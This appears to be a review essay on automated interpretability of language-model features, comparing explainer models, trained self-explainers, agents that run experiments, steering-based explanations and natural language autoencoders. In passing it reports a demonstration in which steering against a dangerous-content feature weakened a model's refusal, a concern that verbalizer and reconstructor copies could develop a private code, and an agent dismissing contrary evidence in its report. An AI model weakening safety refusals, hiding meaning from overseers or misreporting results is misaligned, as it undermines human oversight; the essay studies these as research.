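A stronger language model may write a better explanation because it notices a pattern that a weaker one overlooked, but it can't find a pattern missing from its evidence. For example, negating a neuron's output weights leaves its activations unchanged, so an explainer that sees only activating excerpts can't tell whether the neuron raises or lowers the logit of "she".

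A stronger explainer can still make a good guess about a feature's effect on the output. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of the features that are active where "she" is likely also promote "she", and that the excerpts give no way to tell these features from the rest. An explainer that notices the pattern and always writes "promotes female pronouns" will be right 70% of the time, and no explainer with the same excerpts can do better. A weaker explainer that writes "function words" will never be right about the effect. We should therefore expect stronger explainers to be much better at describing what activates a feature, but only a little better at describing its effect.

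### What a stronger explainer gains

The older evidence covers only explanations of activations. OpenAI found in 2023 that explanations scored higher when a more capable model wrote them. Paulo and colleagues later found little difference between explanations written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and a human.

A more recent comparison in *SAEExplainer* also covers the output. The researchers took three sets of explanations from Neuronpedia, written by GPT-4o mini and by two much stronger models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. They graded them with the input and output tests of Gur-Arieh and colleagues. They also measured generative accuracy, for which a language model writes ten sentences from the explanation. The score is the share of sentences that push the feature above half of its highest recorded activation. These are averages over six layers, two each from Gemma 2 9B,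 Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B, with 300 features per layer:

| Explainer | Generative accuracy | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 27.4 | 57.3 | 59.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0 | 68.2 | 62.2 |
| GPT-5 | 40.5 | 70.6 | 62.5 |
| SAEExplainer (trained for the task) | 48.6 | 73.5 | 67.1 |

GPT-5 beat GPT-4o mini by 13 points on the input test but by only 3 on the output test, where guessing would score 33. In one of the six layers, GPT-5's output score was 2 points lower than GPT-4o mini's. The trained explainer scored higher than GPT-5 on the output test, so there was still room to improve.

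Better evidence seems to improve explanations of output effects more than a better explainer does. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues kept GPT-4o mini as the explainer and added two lists of promoted tokens to its prompt, the output score for Gemma 2 2B's internal vector rose by almost 16 points. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different subject models and judges. If the stronger models were given one of the Neuronpedia prompts that list promoted tokens, some of their small gain on the output test may also have come from that evidence.

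### Explainers trained on the features

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, inserted a feature's direction into their explainers' input in place of a word, without showing them any excerpts, and asked what kind of text activates the feature. They then fine-tuned the explainers to reproduce the feature's explanation on Neuronpedia. The subject model was Llama 3.1 8B, and one explainer was a copy of that model.

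The researchers tested the explainers on 1,550 features that they had kept out of the training data. A language model judged how closely each new explanation agreed with Neuronpedia's, and a simulator measured how well it predicted activations. They also tried the explainers on whole internal vectors, which the training had not covered. All scores are out of 100:

| Explainer | Agreement with Neuronpedia | Simulation, SAE features | Simulation, whole vectors |
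|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained, vectors aligned first | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained, no alignment | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 |
| Neuronpedia's own explanations | 100 | 43.3 | |

The 70B model is more capable, but its internal vectors are longer and use different directions, so it needs a learned conversion to read those of the 8B model. If the conversion starts from random values, the 8B model explains its own features much better than the 70B model does. Training the conversion first to match the two models' vectors nearly removes this advantage on SAE features but leaves a gap of 16 points on whole vectors. Li and colleagues call the advantage privileged access. At least part of it comes from the explainer already using the same directions as the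 subject model, which also reduces the training data it needs. With 0.8% of the training features, the 8B model reached between 71% and 89% of its final scores, while Qwen3-8B, a different model of the same size, reached between 24% and 66% of its own.

The trained explainer's explanations predicted activations slightly better than the Neuronpedia explanations it learned from. Li and colleagues attribute this to noise in the Neuronpedia explanations. Training can average out errors that vary from one feature to the next, but not errors that most of the explanations share. If they usually leave out the words before the active token, or the feature's effect on the model's output, the explainer learns to leave them out too.

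Li and colleagues also trained explainers on measured effects, this time with Qwen3-8B as the subject model. They used activation patching, copying activations at one token, across a block of layers, from one prompt (such as "Rome is the capital of") into another (such as "Paris is the capital of"). The explainer had to predict whether the subject model's answer would change, and to what. Qwen trained on its own results got the whole prediction right 64% of the time, compared with 54% for Llama 3.1 8B trained on the same results and 5% for Qwen without training.

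So a model can learn to predict the outcome of an intervention when its training data contains such outcomes. These interventions replaced whole vectors in short factual sentences, and the explainer had to predict only the model's top answer. The experiment didn't attempt the harder task of predicting how a single feature changes the probabilities of many tokens. Li and colleagues also warn that people must always check such self-descriptions with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

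SAEExplainer also takes a feature's direction in place of a word and trains first on Neuronpedia's explanations, but it then trains on activations. It writes six candidate explanations for each feature, and another model writes four texts from each candidate. A candidate's score is the highest activation its four texts cause. Further training makes the explainer more likely to write the best candidate and less likely to write one that scored at least 15% lower. The researchers ran this process twice.

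The reward can correct some explanations that leave out context, because texts written from them often fail to activate the feature. For example, GPT-5 explained one Llama feature as third-person verbs ending in "-s", but a sentence written from that explanation didn't activate the feature. SAEExplainer explained it as film titles containing "Hates", and a sentence listing three invented titles of that kind reached an activation of 12.4. The highest activation previously recorded was 3.0.

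However, the reward doesn't penalise an explanation for being too narrow. "'Stop' after 'don't'" would get the full reward despite leaving out "won't", and so would the explanation about film titles, even if the feature responded to "hates" everywhere. Explanations that list several things also score well. For a Gemma feature, SAEExplainer listed the Dart programming language, its core library, a particular file, a class called "Zone" and the terms "async" and "Future". The test sentence contained all of them, so the feature's high activation on it doesn't show which ones matter.

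Nothing in the reward depends on the subject model's output, yet the output score rose from 59.2 for the explanations used in training to 67.1. One possible reason is that SAEExplainer receives the feature's direction, which is what later layers use and which no set of excerpts contains. Another is that more specific explanations are easier for a judge to match with steered text. Two further results suggest that a reward based on activations has a cost:

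- In layer 12 of Gemma 2 9B, the researchers compared pools of 2, 6 and 10 candidates. A larger pool makes the reward more selective. Generative accuracy rose with the size of the pool, while the output score fell.
- In the same model, the input score stayed above 80% between 70% and 90% of the way through the layers, but the output score declined to its lowest point. Paulo and colleagues found that effects become easier to explain in later layers, so the decline probably has more to do with what the explainer learned to describe than with the features.

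### Explainers that run experiments

An explainer that writes its own test texts can get evidence that natural excerpts lack. For example, it could try "cup of poison" on a feature that seems to respond to drinks. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built such a system, InterpAgent. It takes a first explanation, writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, and runs them through the subject model. It then grades the explanation in seven ways, looks at where the explanation did worst and proposes a revision. For one feature of a Gemma 2 model, the first explanation was about expressions of knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. Only the revised explanations mentioned that the feature responds to informal French.

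Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared each first explanation with up to four revised ones. A revision ranked first for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini was the explainer, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet, though the Claude result comes from only 60 features. If one original and four revisions were all equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance. By that standard, the revisions by Gemini and Claude were no better than the originals, and those by GPT-4o mini were worse on average. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando instead interpret the results as a consistent improvement that is larger with more capable models. The French example shows that revision can correct an explanation, but these win rates don't show that it usually does.

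The seven grades are also a weak test of whether an explanation identifies the right token. Most of them apply to whole texts. The one adapted from fuzzing highlights one or two random tokens in activating texts and counts how often a language model accepts them as the cause. For a feature that responds to one particular word, a precise explanation would make the model reject most random tokens, so the precise explanation would score lower than a vague one. An explanation that is off by one token could easily pass all seven grades.

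The seven do not measure the output. InterpAgent can run a steering test, but by default the result doesn't affect the ranking. In one demonstration, InterpAgent found a feature related to dangerous content and steered against it. This weakened the model's refusal of one harmful request but not of an unrelated one.

*SAEScientist-Bench* reverses the task. An AI agent gets a concept, such as Portuguese text or reports of clinical symptoms, and has to find the feature that represents it best among 131,072 in one layer of Gemma 2 9B. There are 20 concepts and ten agents, most of them built on models from 2026. An agent can submit up to 64 texts of its own at a time, and the tool returns either the most active features or the activations of features the agent asks about. When the agent has chosen a feature, the researchers compare it with one selected by experts:

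| Score | What it measures | Best agent | Expert's feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | How strongly the feature is active on the concept, relative to other features | 75.4 (Claude Opus 5) | 100 |
| Activation | How well the feature separates texts with the concept from similar and unrelated texts | 92.9 (Kimi K3) | 98.9 |
| Steering | How much steering adds the concept to the model's answers, beyond two controls | 31.5 (Grok 4.6) | 57.8 |

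More capable models did better overall, and their total scores had a rank correlation of 0.8 with a general index of AI capability. Even the best agents nearly matched the experts only at separating texts, and got just over half of the expert score for steering.

The benchmark paper treats this as a gap in the agents' capabilities. However, the agents' tool returns only activations, and the researchers run the steering test after the agent has submitted its choice. The agents therefore had no direct evidence of a feature's effect, whereas at least one expert feature came from a public collection of steering examples. The result shows that a good match on activations is a poor guide to steering, but it doesn't show how well the same agents would do if they could steer. A list of each candidate's promoted tokens would have given them some evidence and takes little computation to produce.

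The Portuguese task shows that activations can be a misleading guide to how well a feature steers. GPT-5.6 Sol chose a feature that was only weakly active on Portuguese, with a rank score of 4 out of 100, so an agent choosing by activation strength would have passed it over. The feature still steered better than the expert's, scoring 88.8 against 85.

Some of the failures were plainly due to a lack of ability. In the same task, Claude Opus 5 wrote matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English, then chose a feature that was more active on the English sentence (4.5) than on the Portuguese one (3.8). Steering with that feature had no effect. GLM-5.2 chose a feature for clinical symptoms that activated at 70 on a medical history without any symptoms, and dismissed the result as negligible in its report. On another task, Opus 5 used the same kind of test well, rejecting a candidate feature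 for cats because the feature was also active on "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter".

Among the systems that revise explanations, the one by Liu and colleagues uses measured changes in the output logits to guide its revisions. InterpAgent and SAEExplainer could in principle do the same, since both already run the subject model, but each would need an output measure in its ranking or reward.

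### Letting a steered model describe what it sees

An explainer can also get evidence about a feature's effect by being steered with it. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) does this with models in which an image encoder turns a picture into vectors that a language model then reads. The researchers gave Gemma 3's encoder a plain white picture, added the direction of one SAE feature at every position, and asked the language model what it saw. They repeated this with InternVL3. The description is an output of the steered model, so it reflects what the later layers do with the feature.

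They compared steering with the usual approach, in which the explainer sees the five images that activate the feature most strongly, and with a combination of the two. One measure uses an image generator to draw pictures from the explanation and tests whether they activate the feature more than random photographs do. A score of 0.5 is chance. For Gemma 3, steering alone scored 0.68. The five images scored 0.79 when a heatmap marked where the feature was active, and the combination scored 0.84.

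Steering helped most when something else in the picture misled the explainer. For one feature, the images that activated it most strongly led to the explanation "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering led to a description of thin, intertwined branches with berries. Photographs of branches often contain birds, so this is the same kind of mistake as explaining a feature by the token next to the active one. In the 300 cases where the two methods differed most on one measure, explanations from heatmaps described an animal instead of the background 125 times. Because these cases were the most extreme, the count doesn't show how common the mistake is.

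Descriptions from steering also improved as the language model grew from 4 to 12 to 27 billion parameters. But all four measures in the study compare an explanation with the images, or the parts of images, that activate the feature, so they can't show that a description is right about the feature's effect, and they may give a correct description a low score.

The same problem affects the untrained Llama model in the experiment by Li and colleagues. They inserted a feature's direction and asked the model to define it. Its answers agreed with Neuronpedia's explanations only about half as well as the trained model's did. Neuronpedia's explanations mostly describe the text that activates a feature, so an answer that correctly described the feature's effect would often have counted as wrong.

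### Rebuilding the vector from the text

Natural language autoencoders check an explanation by testing whether another model can rebuild the original vector from it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed them at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The method explains the whole internal vector at one token, not a single feature. A copy of the subject model, called the verbalizer, receives the vector $h$ and writes a few short paragraphs. A second copy, the reconstructor, sees only the text and produces a vector $\hat h$. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

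$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average vector. Always answering with the average scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. Training rewards the verbalizer for texts that the reconstructor can use and, at the same time, teaches the reconstructor to use them.

Without initial training, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read the source text and described what a model would need to "think about" to predict the next words. Claude Opus 4.5 never saw the vectors, so these summaries were informed guesses. Training on them gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Because the two copies could have developed a private code, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated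 them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely on the ordinary meaning of the text.

Even so, the explanations contain many false details. For example, one explanation wrongly described a text about Korean historical records as mentioning a specific chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations, as were claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens compared with those that appeared once. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstruction score rose.

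Reconstruction may even reward guessing. As a simplified model, suppose that part of the vector represents the name of a king as a direction of length 1, and that every possible king has his own direction at right angles to the others. The verbalizer names the right king with probability $p$. The reconstructor keeps its average error lowest by adding the named king's direction with length $p$. Its squared error on this part is then $(1-p)^2$ when the name is right and $1+p^2$ when it is wrong, and the average is

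$$p(1-p)^2+(1-p)(1+p^2)=1-p^2$$

If the verbalizer leaves the name out, the error is 1. If it names a king and is right 30% of the time, the average error falls to 0.91, so guessing lowers the error even when the name is usually wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think it less likely that the training directly encourages false claims, because the rate of false claims didn't rise. But we would also expect a steady rate if the verbalizer had learned to guess from the summaries and training never discouraged guessing.

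The reconstructor could still help identify false claims, and the researchers tested this by deleting claims one at a time. On average, deleting a true claim increased the error more than deleting a false one, but the results for single texts were too noisy to rely on. The results also cover only claims about the source text, which a reader can check against that text, unlike claims about what the model is planning.

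Reconstruction also doesn't separate claims about where a vector comes from and claims about what it does. The reconstructor could produce the same vector from "The text is about food" and "the next word is probably 'jelly'". To test an effect, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited an explanation and steered the model with the difference between the vectors reconstructed from the original and edited versions. Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with related words, and the model then ended the second line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. They point out that the vector reconstructed from the edited text might promote the word "mouse" whether or not the model had been planning to write "rabbit".

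Their second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, without mentioning odd numbers. Steering with the difference made odd answers much more common than steering with a random vector did. This is good evidence that the explanation was right about the reward. But the model's behaviour here depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers tested only one claim in a long explanation.
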